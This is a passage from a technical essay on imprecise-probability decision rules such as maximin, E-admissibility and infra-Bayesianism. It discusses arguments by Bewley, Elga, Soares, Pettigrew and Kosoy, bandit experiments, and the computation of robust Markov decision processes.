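Bewley calls inertia "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality", and he defines the status quo in three ways. In the first, an opportunity arises to which the agent had given zero probability, and the status quo is what the agent was already planning to do. In the second, the agent foresees the opportunity but can treat it separately from its other affairs, and the status quo is not to use it. He proves that if the opportunities are independent in a suitable sense, the agent can follow such a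 policy without choosing a plan that some alternative beats under every distribution. Without independence, there may be no such policy. In the third, the agent has too little foresight to plan for everything, so it makes rough plans and changes them only for a clear improvement.

Under these definitions, an agent can't pick its status quo to suit itself. It also can't be exploited through a cycle of trades that each cost it a little. If every switch is an improvement under every distribution, a series of surprise offers can't lead the agent back to where it started with less money. When the agent foresees the offers, the requirement to choose an unbeaten plan prevents the same loss.

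However, the status quo in all three senses is the agent's own plan, so inertia supports non-interference only if the agent wasn't already interfering or planning to. Suppose a road builder discovers a village on the planned route. Inertia then favours driving the road through the village unless rerouting is better under every distribution.

A further problem is that infra-Bayesian agents choose a complete policy at the start, so they have no earlier plan to fall back on. Bewley raises this problem himself and concedes that such an agent could just as rationally choose a plan that is neither better nor worse than its initial position.

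One of his examples also shows why an agent can't justify inertia by failing to plan. A borrower will earn either 3 or 5 next year and puts the chance of the lower income between 1/6 and 1/3. There is a small chance that someone will offer insurance against the lower income. A borrower who ignores this possibility may reasonably borrow 2, and if the offer then comes, accepting it won't be better under every distribution. But borrowing slightly more and planning to buy a little insurance would have been better under every distribution, however unlikely the offer was. The same reasoning applies to someone who could have foreseen a meeting with a stranger but made no plan for it.

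### Elga's two bets

All of these rules assume that an agent may reasonably have a set of probabilities. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational agent would not have one. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems unreasonable, so suppose an agent's probability for this is the interval from 10% to 80%. The agent then gets two offers in quick succession, and knows beforehand that both are coming.

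| | Toothpaste | Something else |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | $15 |
| Bet B | $15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | $5 | $5 |

Taking both bets guarantees $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both. But across the agent's probability interval, the expected value of bet A ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10, so a permissive rule like E-admissibility allows the agent to refuse each bet when it is offered, and therefore to refuse both.

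Elga considers several ways for the agent to avoid refusing both bets and rejects them all. The agent could use the midpoint of its interval, 45%. It would then value a $100 ticket on toothpaste at exactly $45, and if the evidence can't justify an exact probability, it is hard to see how it could justify an exact price. Or the agent's interval could narrow to fit its actions, so that refusing bet A makes it more confident of toothpaste. But then someone who puts on a raincoat should become more confident of rain, although choosing a coat is no evidence about the weather.

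Another suggestion is that an agent that refuses bet A should plan to accept bet B and keep to its plan. Elga compares an agent that has refused bet A with one that was never offered it. If both care only about money, bet B offers them the same gains and losses, so he sees no reason why only the second should be free to refuse it. He makes the same objection to a rule that condemns the sequence of two refusals but neither refusal by itself.

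An agent that uses maximin will accept both bets if it looks ahead. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, shows that the agent should consider what it will later do about bet B when it decides on bet A. If it refuses A, it will later refuse B, which could lose $7.50 on average, and it will end up with nothing. If it accepts A, it will later accept B, because holding both guarantees $5, while holding A alone could lose $5 on average. Since $5 is better than nothing, it accepts both. The proof assumes that the agent is sure it will remain rational, keep the same beliefs and remember its first choice. Under the same assumptions, E-admissibility and maximality still permit it to refuse both. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, also defend maximin against Elga, and Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions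 about sequences of choices are too strong.

An infra-Bayesian agent reaches the same result more simply. It compares complete policies, sees that taking both bets guarantees $5 while refusing both yields nothing, and has no reason to change its policy partway through. Elga's complaint about exact prices partly applies, since the agent would pay exactly $10 for the $100 ticket. But it would demand $80 to sell one, and the gap between the two prices reflects its uncertainty.

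Susanna Rinard's reply, *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, defends the more permissive approach by treating imprecise probabilities as a form of vagueness. There are many reasonable ways to draw the line between bald and not bald. A man who counts as bald on all of them is definitely bald, but if he counts as bald on only some, it is indeterminate whether he is bald. Likewise, an action is determinately permissible if every probability function in the set permits it, determinately impermissible if none does, and of indeterminate permissibility otherwise. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, also answers Elga by treating imprecise credences as vague.

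In the two-bet case, refusing A is a mistake if the probability of toothpaste is below 0.6, and refusing B is a mistake if that probability is above 0.4. Every probability is in at least one of these ranges, so an agent that refuses both bets has determinately made a mistake, although it is indeterminate which refusal was the mistake. Rinard's theory gives the same verdict on bet B whether or not the agent turned down bet A, so Elga's comparison of the two agents doesn't apply. But the theory gives less guidance. In the hostile-or-friendly case, it is indeterminate whether the agent may leave the stranger alone, and also whether it may intervene.

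Even if Elga is right, his conclusion has limited force against infra-Bayesianism. He argues against the claim that a perfectly rational agent with unlimited computing power may have imprecise probabilities. He allows that theories like maximin might describe how less than perfect agents should act, and says his argument doesn't count against them on that reading. Infra-Bayesianism gives an agent a set of beliefs about other agents mainly because the agent can't compute what agents as powerful as itself will do.

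### Suspending judgement

In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) defends imprecise probabilities without appealing to limits on computing power, which is how he distinguishes his view from infra-Bayesianism. He thinks evidence sometimes gives us no reason to weigh considerations one way rather than another. His main example is whether a pause in AI development would make a global catastrophe less likely. A pause might let safety research catch up, or it might give an advantage to less careful developers. Someone who has studied the arguments may be unable to say that either effect is more likely, but also not think they are equally likely.

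One sign of this attitude is that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice. Suppose each payoff from leaving the stranger alone rises by 1. An agent that had thought the two options exactly equal should now leave the stranger alone. But intervening still yields more if the stranger is hostile (−8 instead of −9), so maximality still permits both.

Many people would have the agent average over its set, giving each distribution equal weight if it has no reason to prefer other weights. DiGiovanni replies that the result depends on what the agent averages over. In the hostile-or-friendly case, giving equal weight to every value of $h$ makes hostility 50% likely, and the agent leaves the stranger alone. Suppose instead that the stranger is friendly if and only if it is well fed, unafraid and honest, and that these conditions are independent. If the agent knows nothing about any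 of them and gives each a probability of one half, the stranger has a 1/8 chance of being friendly, so $h$ is 7/8 and the agent should intervene. DiGiovanni accepts that any particular interval is somewhat arbitrary too, but thinks it is less arbitrary than a single number.

Another objection is that skilled forecasters give precise probabilities for political events and do much better than chance. He answers that their success doesn't show how precise we should be about unfamiliar questions such as the far future, and that moderate imprecision about each of several variables can add up to severe imprecision about an action's value.

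Clifton's *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* gives a shorter argument. It says we would find it silly if a friend put the chance of rain at 0.50496847, so we already reject arbitrarily precise beliefs and only have to decide how imprecise to be. This isn't enough to answer Elga, because he can construct a pair of bets like A and B for any interval, however narrow, so a little imprecision needs as much defense as a lot. A 2026 forum post that shares Elga's title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses his argument to dismiss the claim that impartial altruists have no grounds for preferring any action to another.

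DiGiovanni uses maximality, which can permit almost any choice if beliefs are imprecise enough. For example, it may not favour a malaria charity over one that grants wishes to sick children, because saving lives affects population, technology and the natural world in ways nobody can add up. He replies that the rule gives sensible advice about everyday goals, such as not walking blindly into traffic, and that the trouble comes from trying to count every consequence for everyone forever.

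When several actions remain, he suggests choosing between them for other reasons, which could include moral constraints on how we may treat people. This is a second way to reach non-interference. An agent that can't tell whether intervening would do more good than harm might leave the stranger alone because it believes it shouldn't disarm people without good cause. Unlike Bewley's inertia, this belief would also favour returning weapons the agent had already taken. But the agent must already hold the belief, since its uncertainty only removes the competing argument that intervening would produce better results.

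### Which rules can an agent learn with?

Kosoy has looked for replacements for maximin by asking which decision rules an agent can learn with. A hypothesis and a policy together allow a set $\Theta$ of distributions over short stretches of the agent's history. She considers rules that give each such set a score $D(\Theta)$, which changes only slightly when the set changes slightly. The agent picks the policy with the highest score. For maximin, the score is the lowest expected reward in the set. Learnability is defined as before, with $D$ in place of the lower expectation.

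Her test is whether certain natural collections remain learnable. One example is the collection of all environments with finitely many states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other, so that there are no traps. Maximin passes, and so does the weighted rule, which Kosoy calls mesomism:

$$D_t(\Theta) = t \max_{\theta \in \Theta} E_\theta[r] + (1-t) \min_{\theta \in \Theta} E_\theta[r]$$

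Rules that never give a larger set a lower score also seem to pass. Γ-maximax is one of them, since adding distributions cannot lower the best case. Kosoy finds these rules uninteresting because the agent can treat whatever resolves its uncertainty as a helpful partner.

The test excludes some rules that look reasonable. For example, an agent that cares about health and wealth might score each policy by adding its worst case for health to its worst case for wealth, with each calculated separately. Kosoy reports that rules that add the worst cases of two different rewards fail in general. So do most rules that add a worst case to a score that rises with the size of the set, though mesomism has this form and passes. She doesn't know whether any other rules pass. If none do, she thinks this would be a new kind of justification for maximin, since as far as she knows, nobody has used learnability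 to derive a decision rule from axioms.

The test doesn't apply to several of maximin's main rivals. Minimax regret depends on how other policies would have performed, and $\Theta$ describes only the policy the agent is considering. E-admissibility, maximality and Bewley's rule don't score policies. Among the rules that pass, learnability doesn't determine the value of $t$. In the hostile-or-friendly case, a mesomist leaves the stranger alone if $t$ is above 2/9 and intervenes if it is below, and both kinds of agent can learn equally well.

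## What does worst-case caution cost, and is it rational?

An agent can learn equally well with many degrees of pessimism, so learnability alone can't justify always assuming the worst. Whether the maximin rule is reasonable also depends on what an agent gains and loses by following it.

### Two bandits

In the interval bandit built by Aryal and colleagues, their infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, whose payout rate is between 0.4 and 0.8, rather than the first, whose rate is between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of payout rates. A Bayesian agent certain that the first arm is better always pulls that arm, and if the rates are really 0.3 and 0.8, it gives up 0.5 a pull compared with the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent gives up at most 0.3 a pull, which happens if the rates are 0.7 and 0.4.

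Few Bayesians would be that certain. Aryal and colleagues admit that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed rates would also pull the second arm, because its average rate under that prior is 0.6, against 0.5 for the first. They claim only that the ranges don't determine which prior a Bayesian should hold, and that her choice of arm depends on that prior.

The comparison can also go the other way, because the maximin rule secures the highest worst-case reward but not always the lowest worst-case regret. Suppose the first arm's range ran from 0.3 to 1. The infra-Bayesian agent would still pull the second arm, because its worst-case rate of 0.4 is higher than the first arm's 0.3. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would pull the first, which now has an average rate of 0.65. She could lose at most 0.5 per pull relative to the better arm, while the infra-Bayesian agent could lose 0.6.

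In the trap bandit, the better-paying arm sometimes loses 1,000 if the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky, while each Bayesian in the table started with a probability for it and always took the arm with the highest expected value. Regret is again measured against the best policy for someone who knew the true world.

| Worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Runs with a catastrophe |
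|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian who expects 99% risky | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian who expects 1% risky | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% safe | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 99% safe | Bayesian who expects 1% risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

These figures fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. Each pull of that arm loses an average of 10 to the trap and gains 0.4 from the better payout rate, for a regret of 9.6. In the median run, then, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the trapped arm once and the misinformed Bayesian pulled it 63 or 64 times. That Bayesian keeps pulling the arm until a catastrophe reveals that the world is risky. Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it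 were true. With the same wrong prior, its median regret was hardly any better, at 595.2.

The result in mostly safe worlds doesn't change when we include the rare disasters that caution is meant to prevent. Medians leave these out, which may look unfair to the infra-Bayesian agent. But the Bayesian's regret in a risky world is about 600, and 1% of the worlds are risky, so they add about 6 to its average regret, which is still far below 39.6.

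The payoffs also show how wrong a prior has to be before the maximin rule helps. Once a Bayesian knows which arm has the higher reward, pulling it gains 0.4 in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so she avoids it whenever she puts the chance of a risky world above 4%. A Bayesian with no information who settled on 50% would have been as careful as the infra-Bayesian agent, and would have given up as much reward in safe worlds. The experiment shows that maximin protects an agent from a badly overconfident prior, but a 50% prior would have given the same protection.

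The test has only two arms and two kinds of world. It can confirm that the program behaves as the theory predicts and measure how much reward the cautious agent gives up at these payoffs, but it can't show whether the settings where people would use such agents are more like the risky worlds or the safe ones. Both agents also had the true world among their hypotheses, so the test leaves out the situation infra-Bayesianism was designed for.

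### Soares's case against maximin

Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, argued against the maximin rule in *Knightian uncertainty*, some years before infra-Bayesianism existed. He had already shown that a Bayesian can make the same choices as a maximin agent if she is certain that nature will resolve every ambiguity against her, or if she cares only about the least convenient of the worlds she considers possible. He finds the belief paranoid and the preference strange, and he rejects the maximin rule for the same reasons.

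His main example is the Game of Drawers. An agent faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (average $3) | $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (average $5) | $10 |

If the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the box, the worst-case expected value is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B. A maximin agent therefore opens drawer A and loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. A Bayesian who thinks the boxes equally likely values drawer A at $4 and drawer B at $6, so she opens drawer B. Soares concludes that maximin is too defensive about the Knightian part of the agent's uncertainty and still reckless about the rest.

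Some of the trouble comes from measuring outcomes in dollars rather than by how much they matter to the person. A Bayesian who was sure she faced Box 1 would also open drawer A, unless losing $1,000 hurt her more than the average suggests. Soares agrees, and he thinks caution belongs in how much a loss hurts. He would refuse to pay $1 million for a bet that returns $2,000,001 if a coin lands heads, and he would refuse the same bet on tails, but he would take both together because they guarantee a dollar. Losing a million dollars would hurt him more than winning a million would help, which is enough to explain these choices.

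This explains caution about large stakes, but it can't explain the choices people make between Ellsberg's urns. Every bet there pays either $100 or nothing, so no single probability is consistent with preferring the known urn for both colours, however much a person values $100. Soares would presumably call that preference a mistake. The dispute is then about whether an agent may treat an unknown proportion differently from a known one, and appeals to utility don't settle that.

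A prior over imprecise hypotheses can make the agent less cautious in the Game of Drawers. Suppose the agent gives weight $w$ to the hypothesis that the boxes are equally likely and the remaining weight to a hypothesis that leaves their probabilities unspecified. Drawer A then scores $4w + 3(1-w)$ and drawer B scores $6w + 2(1-w)$, so the agent opens drawer B if $w$ is above 1/3.

Soares also argues that the rule makes it harder to be humble about one's own reasoning. Suppose a tennis match is over, and a trusted friend hands the agent a complicated logical sentence that is true only if a particular player won. Until the agent works out whether the sentence is true, it knows only that the right probability is either 0 or 1. According to Soares, a maximin agent with that uncertainty would refuse to bet at billion-to-one odds, even if it could choose which player to back. But if the agent can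 choose by a coin toss that the bookmaker can't predict, it accepts the bet, because it wins half the time under every distribution in its set. Even without a coin, it would bet if it gave a weight of more than about two in a billion to the hypothesis that the players had equal chances.

His complaint that such agents are "forced to play defensively forever" is correct for an agent with one imprecise hypothesis, like the one in the interval bandit, but not for an agent that also has more favourable hypotheses and can test them without losing much, as in the bets on the odd-numbered bits.

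Soares ends with an imaginary conversation in which he asks a maximin agent, "Why ain't you rich?" He was as careful as the agent whenever there was a real adversary, such as a bookmaker who had scanned both their brains, and he made more money the rest of the time. The trap bandit supports his argument in mostly safe worlds. But the argument assumes that a Bayesian can tell when an adversary is present and describe what it will do. Bob lost money to Omega because none of his hypotheses allowed the question to depend on his bet. He could have added one that did, but no Bayesian can do this fully for an opponent too complex to model.

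Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism for this case, as she explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Soares advises widening one's error bars and expecting surprises in such cases. This is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee how well the agent will do.

His most serious objection is that the maximin rule treats some of an agent's ignorance as if it were a feature of the world. All of the ignorance is in the agent's head, so he sees no principled way to decide which part to average over and which part to treat as hostile. In the Game of Drawers, the agent opens one drawer or the other depending on how it classifies its uncertainty about the box. A defender of infra-Bayesianism can answer that an agent should average where it can compute a probability and assume the worst where it can't. This principle is reasonable, but people don't always apply it. In the trap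 bandit, the designers could easily have given risky worlds a probability but chose not to.

### When every action looks catastrophic

Soares points out that nobody can plan for the true worst case, because there is always some chance that the bet was a lie and everyone is about to suffer horribly. Other critics extend this to a dilemma about the size of the credal set. A maximin agent with a narrow set will rarely choose differently from a Bayesian. If the set is wide enough to change the agent's choices, every action looks catastrophic and the agent picks the least catastrophic one.

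An agent can still choose well when every action looks catastrophic. A disaster that is about equally bad whatever the agent does, like the meteor, has little effect on which action scores highest, as long as the agent's prior gives enough weight to a hypothesis under which life goes on as normal.

The prior helps less when one of the actions creates the danger. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to let her flat to a stranger. On her best guess, letting it gains 10, while leaving it empty gains nothing and risks nothing. If she gives weight $\varepsilon$ to the hypothesis that the tenant might do anything, including start a fire that would cost her 1,000, she should let the flat only if

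$$10(1-\varepsilon) > 1000\varepsilon$$

so $\varepsilon$ must be below about 1%. Few people could say with confidence whether their doubt about a stranger is above or below 1%. The prior removes the absurd conclusion that she should never let a flat, but it leaves her with a decision that depends on a number she can hardly estimate.

The dilemma also assumes that the agent's only imprecise hypothesis is that anything could happen. Infra-Bayesianism is more useful when the agent has hypotheses that limit some things and leave others open, such as "this tenant will pay the rent at least nine months in ten". These need less detail than a Bayesian's hypotheses because they don't have to describe the whole world, but how much less is open to dispute. A limit on missed rent doesn't make letting the flat look safe if the worst case still includes a fire. The hypothesis must also limit the chances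 of fire, flood, theft and everything else that could ruin the owner, and by then it may be nearly as detailed as a full description. Defenders of the theory can reply that a Bayesian needs a full description, which no real agent can produce.

Another criticism applies when the imagined adversary is pictured as a force of decay that drags whatever the agent doesn't control towards disorder. Some states are worse than disorder. A student who guesses at random on a quiz with five options per question will get about 20% right, while a student with a consistent misconception may get none right. A field full of landmines is worse than bare ground. Random interference tends to improve such states, so an agent that treated disorder as the worst case would protect them when it should disrupt them.

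However, the formal rule takes the minimum over whatever distributions the credal set contains, so the worst case can be a minefield rather than disorder. In the quiz, a maximin agent that knows nothing about the answers would choose its answers at random. Any fixed set of answers could score zero, while rolling a five-sided die guarantees an expected score of 20%, provided that whoever set the quiz couldn't foresee the rolls. The criticism is still a useful warning, because an agent can guard only against outcomes that its hypotheses allow.

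Infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's later extension of the theory, has more trouble with bad outcomes because its agents can act only as if no event had negative value. An informal example suggests why worst-case reasoning might lead to this. Suppose an agent cares whether a certain kind of suffering occurs anywhere. Preventing it nearby doesn't improve the worst case if it may be occurring somewhere the agent can't check. Creating something good nearby does, because the good thing has then definitely occurred. Such an agent would work to create good things and make no effort to prevent bad ones, although most people think that creating suffering is bad in itself. In ordinary infra-Bayesianism, giving some weight to a hypothesis that limits what happens out of sight would restore the reason to prevent suffering.

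### Would a maximin agent choose the maximin rule?

Arguments about particular bets often end in stalemate because people's intuitions about the bets differ. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, proposes a test that doesn't depend on those intuitions. Suppose an agent uses its decision rule to choose among decision rules before it knows what decision it will face. The rule is self-undermining if the agent would pick a different one. Pettigrew argues that a self-undermining rule can't be correct. If it were, using it would be irrational, because the rule itself implies this. But it can't be irrational to use the correct rule.

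He prefers this test to arguments like Elga's, which rely on a special sequence of bets that a rule handles badly. A rule might do well enough elsewhere to make up for that, so he considers the whole range of decisions an agent might face.

Pettigrew (2025), in *Choosing from a point of view*, describes two bets that can serve as a simple example of the problem. Each costs £1 and pays £3. One pays if a tennis player called Paolini wins her match, and the other pays if she loses. Suppose an agent knows nothing about her chances, and a fair coin will decide which bet it is offered. Once it hears the offer, a maximin agent declines, since either bet could lose £1. Before the coin toss, however, a plan to accept whichever bet comes up is worth

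$$\tfrac12 \times 2 + \tfrac12 \times (-1) = 0.5$$

pounds if she wins, and the same if she loses. Declining is worth nothing, so by the maximin rule the agent should want someone who doesn't follow the maximin rule to choose for it.

Pettigrew's general test has two options and two possible states of the world, with each of the four payoffs drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. He compared the maximin rule with a Bayesian who uses the midpoint of the same credal set. For sets in which the probability of one state ranges from 0 to some limit, the Bayesian had a higher guaranteed expected payoff than the maximin rule.

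An agent that knows nothing about the state earns 0.6 on average in either state if it always picks the option with the higher minimum. A Bayesian who thinks the states equally likely picks the option with the higher total and earns about 0.617 on average in either state. No way of choosing guarantees a higher average, so a maximin agent that could appoint someone to choose for it would appoint the Bayesian.

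In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) uphold the charge against maximin only for certain kinds of uncertainty about which decision the agent will face. They quote the philosopher David Lewis's comparison to a consumer magazine that rates a rival magazine a best buy and itself unacceptable. E-admissibility and maximality do better in their analysis because an agent that follows either rule can choose as some Bayesian would. However, the agent must not choose at random among the permitted options or act on different probabilities in different decisions.

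The tennis example depends on the coin toss. If the bookmaker knows who will win and chooses which bet to offer, accepting loses £1 every time, and the agent is right to decline. If the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the offer as well as the match, only a plan to accept could lose £1, so the agent keeps its rule. Pettigrew found a similar result for a maximin agent that uses no probabilities. Whatever rule it adopts, it might face a decision in which every option yields nothing, so all rules have the same worst case and the agent has no reason to replace its own.

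An infra-Bayesian agent passes the test in the tennis example even when a coin decides which bet it is offered. It chooses a complete policy before the toss, so it plans to accept either bet. If it then hears that it can bet on a win, its updated beliefs still include the bet on a loss that it would have taken had the coin landed the other way. Accepting is worth £0.50 whatever happens, while declining is worth −£0.50 if Paolini wins, so the agent accepts. Philosophers call this resolute choice. It works only for an agent willing to count branches that didn't happen, as the agent at the three-colour urn was.

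Pettigrew thinks that for agents with imprecise beliefs, resolute choice amounts to permissivism, the view that several precise probabilities are reasonable and an agent may pick one and act on it. This is convincing when chance decides which decision the agent faces. In the tennis example, the infra-Bayesian agent bets exactly like a Bayesian who gives Paolini an even chance, and its Knightian uncertainty has no effect. That uncertainty would still affect the choice if another agent decided which bet to offer, which is the case that matters most for uncertainty about others.

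Pettigrew proves that expected utility theory passes the test, but the proof assumes that the state of the world doesn't depend on what the agent chooses. He leaves open whether causal and evidential decision theory pass. If a causal decision theorist will meet Omega next week, and Omega hasn't yet made its prediction, she would do better to adopt a rule that one-boxes, so her theory seems to recommend a different theory. If agents that predict others are common, the test may exclude other theories besides maximin.

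### The problem of choosing a prior

A prior over imprecise hypotheses helps with several of these objections, but someone has to choose its weights. Suppose the designers of the trap bandit had given weight $w$ to the hypothesis that the world is safe, and had left it wholly unspecified otherwise whether the world was safe or risky. Once the agent knew which arm paid better, it would pull that arm only if

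$$0.4w > 9.6(1-w)$$

so $w$ would have to be above 0.96. A Bayesian faces the same threshold of 4%. The designers would have had to decide whether their doubt was above or below it, which is the kind of estimate that Knightian uncertainty had let them avoid.

They could make the weights imprecise too. But if $w$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the agent again assumes that the world is risky and loses about 40 in each safe world. If they narrow the range, they have to choose its limits, and the lower limit then determines what the agent does.

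Every learner has to choose a prior. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* cites the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory, which imply that an agent can't consider all environments equally possible, or even all of them possible. An infra-Bayesian agent still needs a prior, but the prior can contain less because its hypotheses can leave most of the environment undescribed.

The weights also matter less when an agent can experiment safely for a long time, as it could when it bet on another agent's bits. In single encounters, and wherever there are traps, the weights matter as much as they do for a Bayesian.

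More time doesn't make up for a hypothesis that the designers left out, such as fixed payout rates in the interval bandit.

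## Can these decision rules be computed and learned?

Designers can add hypotheses to reduce the risk of leaving out the right one, but a longer list takes more computing. An agent that follows the maximin rule has three separate tasks. It has to evaluate a policy by finding the policy's worst expected result over the whole credal set. It has to find the best policy available. And if it starts with several hypotheses, it has to gather enough data to learn which ones it can rely on. In a given problem, one of these tasks can be easy and another very hard.

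### A single decision

Suppose an agent has a list of actions and a credal set with finitely many corners $\nu_1, \dots, \nu_m$, so that every distribution in the set is a weighted average of these. An action's expected value under a weighted average of the corners is never lower than its lowest expected value at a corner, so its worst case is at a corner. An agent that can't randomise calculates each action's expected value at each corner and takes the action whose lowest value is highest.

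If the agent can randomise, let $x_a$ be the probability with which it takes action $a$. It then solves

$$\text{maximise } v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x_a\, E_{\nu_j}[r(a,b)] \ge v \;\text{ for } j = 1,\dots,m, \qquad \sum_a x_a = 1, \quad x_a \ge 0$$

Here $v$ is the payoff the agent can guarantee, and each corner contributes one constraint. This is a linear program, which known methods can solve in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Computer scientists usually call such methods efficient. The same program works for an infradistribution with finitely many corners if we multiply each corner's expected value by its scale $\lambda_j$ and add its constant $b_j$.

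In Troffaes's example of six bets on a coin, the credal set has two corners, and the program's solution is the mixture of bets 2 and 3 that guarantees 2.4. Every linear program has a dual program, whose solution proves that the first solution is the best possible. Here the dual solution is a 0.4 chance of heads. At that chance, bets 2 and 3 are both worth 2.4 and the other four are worth less, so no mixture of bets can guarantee more than 2.4.

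Some credal sets have too many corners to list. Suppose there are 20 possible states and the agent knows only that none has a probability above 1/10. Each corner divides the probability equally among ten of the states, so there are 184,756 corners. But the worst case for an action is the average of its ten lowest payoffs. In general, if a modest number of linear constraints on the probabilities define the set, we can replace the search for the worst distribution with its dual. We then have a single linear program with one main constraint for each state and don't need to list the corners.

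### Many steps and the rectangularity condition

Plans that unfold over time are harder to compute. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions between two actions and sees one of two possible observations after each decision. It might have to act in any of 1,023 situations, so it has $2^{1023}$ deterministic policies, far too many to check one by one.

An agent that knows the probabilities can avoid this search if its problem is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent starts with a guess at the value of each state. For each state, it then calculates the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state under each action, and takes the highest total as the state's new value. It repeats this until the values settle. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026),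 the number of operations in one pass is about the number of states squared, multiplied by the number of actions, or 50,000 for 100 states and five actions.

In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only that the transition probabilities $P$ belong to some set $\mathcal{U}$. It looks for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}} E^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

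We can picture an adversary who picks $P$ before the process starts. In Grand-Clément's basic model, the adversary cannot change $P$ afterwards, although the agent can change its behaviour as it observes more.

The problem becomes manageable if the worst case can be chosen separately in each state. This condition is called rectangularity. Formally, the set is s-rectangular if it is a product of one set for each state,

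$$\mathcal{U} = \mathcal{U}_{s_1} \times \mathcal{U}_{s_2} \times \cdots$$

so the true probabilities in one state tell the agent nothing about those in another. A stricter version also separates the actions within each state. Under either version, the agent can still work state by state. Let $P_s(a,s')$ be the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$. The new value of state $s$ is

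$$v(s) = \max_{x} \min_{P_s\in\mathcal{U}_s} \sum_a x_a \sum_{s'} P_s(a,s')\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big)$$

This is the single decision from the previous subsection, with the current estimate of future value added to the reward. If linear constraints define each $\mathcal{U}_s$, the agent solves one linear program per state on each pass. According to *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023), an optimal policy can be found in polynomial time when the set is convex and rectangular. That policy need only depend on the current state, though it may have to randomise.

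The calculation takes longer for a more patient agent, whose $\gamma$ is closer to 1, because each pass multiplies the largest possible error by $\gamma$. Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 22 passes when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and about 230 when it is 0.99. Infra-Bayesian learnability concerns the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, where this planning method is slowest.

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports that without rectangularity, the general problem is strongly NP-hard even when the set is convex. A polynomial-time method for it would also solve many other problems that most computer scientists believe have no such method, and the problem stays hard even when all the numbers involved are small. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) reports that even evaluating one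 fixed policy can be this hard, and that the best policy may have to depend on the whole history. It also finds that some non-rectangular sets allow state-by-state calculation, but that these sets don't give a "genuinely distinct assessment of policy performance". These are worst-case results, so a particular non-rectangular problem may still be easy.

### An opponent with a hidden habit

Uncertainty about another agent can easily violate the rectangularity condition. Suppose another player hides a coin in one hand, and the agent earns 1 for guessing which. They play once in each of two rooms, which are two states. The agent knows that the player uses the same hand in both rooms, but not which one. The set of possible players is not rectangular because the hand used in one room determines the hand used in the other. To make it rectangular, we would have to add players who use the left hand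 in one room and the right hand in the other.

| Agent's plan | Guarantee if the hand never changes | Guarantee if each room is separate |
|---|---|---|
| Guess left, then right | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin in both rooms | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin, then guess the hand just seen | 1.5 | 0.5 |

We assume that the other player can't foresee the coin tosses. If the agent uses the true set, it does best by remembering what it saw. Memory doesn't help if it uses the rectangular set, because that set allows the other player's habit to change between the first room and the second. The rectangular set contains the true one, so any guarantee calculated from it is valid, but it leaves out the one fact that would have let the agent learn, which is that the habit stays the same. The shopkeeper couldn't learn for the same reason when she left her doubt unspecified afresh every week.

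Rectangularity also bears on dynamic consistency. In the three-colour urn, the chance of hearing "not yellow" and the chance of red after hearing it both depend on the number of black balls. A rectangular set would let the two vary independently. Even before the announcement, betting on black would then guarantee nothing and betting on red would guarantee 1/3, so the agent would plan to bet on red and never change its mind. It would stay consistent without the constant $b$, but its guarantee would fall from 2/3 to 1/3 because the enlarged set no longer requires that exactly 60 balls be black or yellow.

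Sometimes a more detailed description of the state solves the problem. If "the coin was in the left hand" is part of the state in the second room, the worst case in each state is again independent of the others, and the agent can calculate the 1.5 exactly. This works because one observation reveals the whole habit. If the player used the left hand with a fixed but unknown probability, no single observation would reveal that probability, and the agent would need to keep a longer record. With 20 yes-or-no observations, there are about a million possible records, and each might need its own state.

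### Storing only the corners

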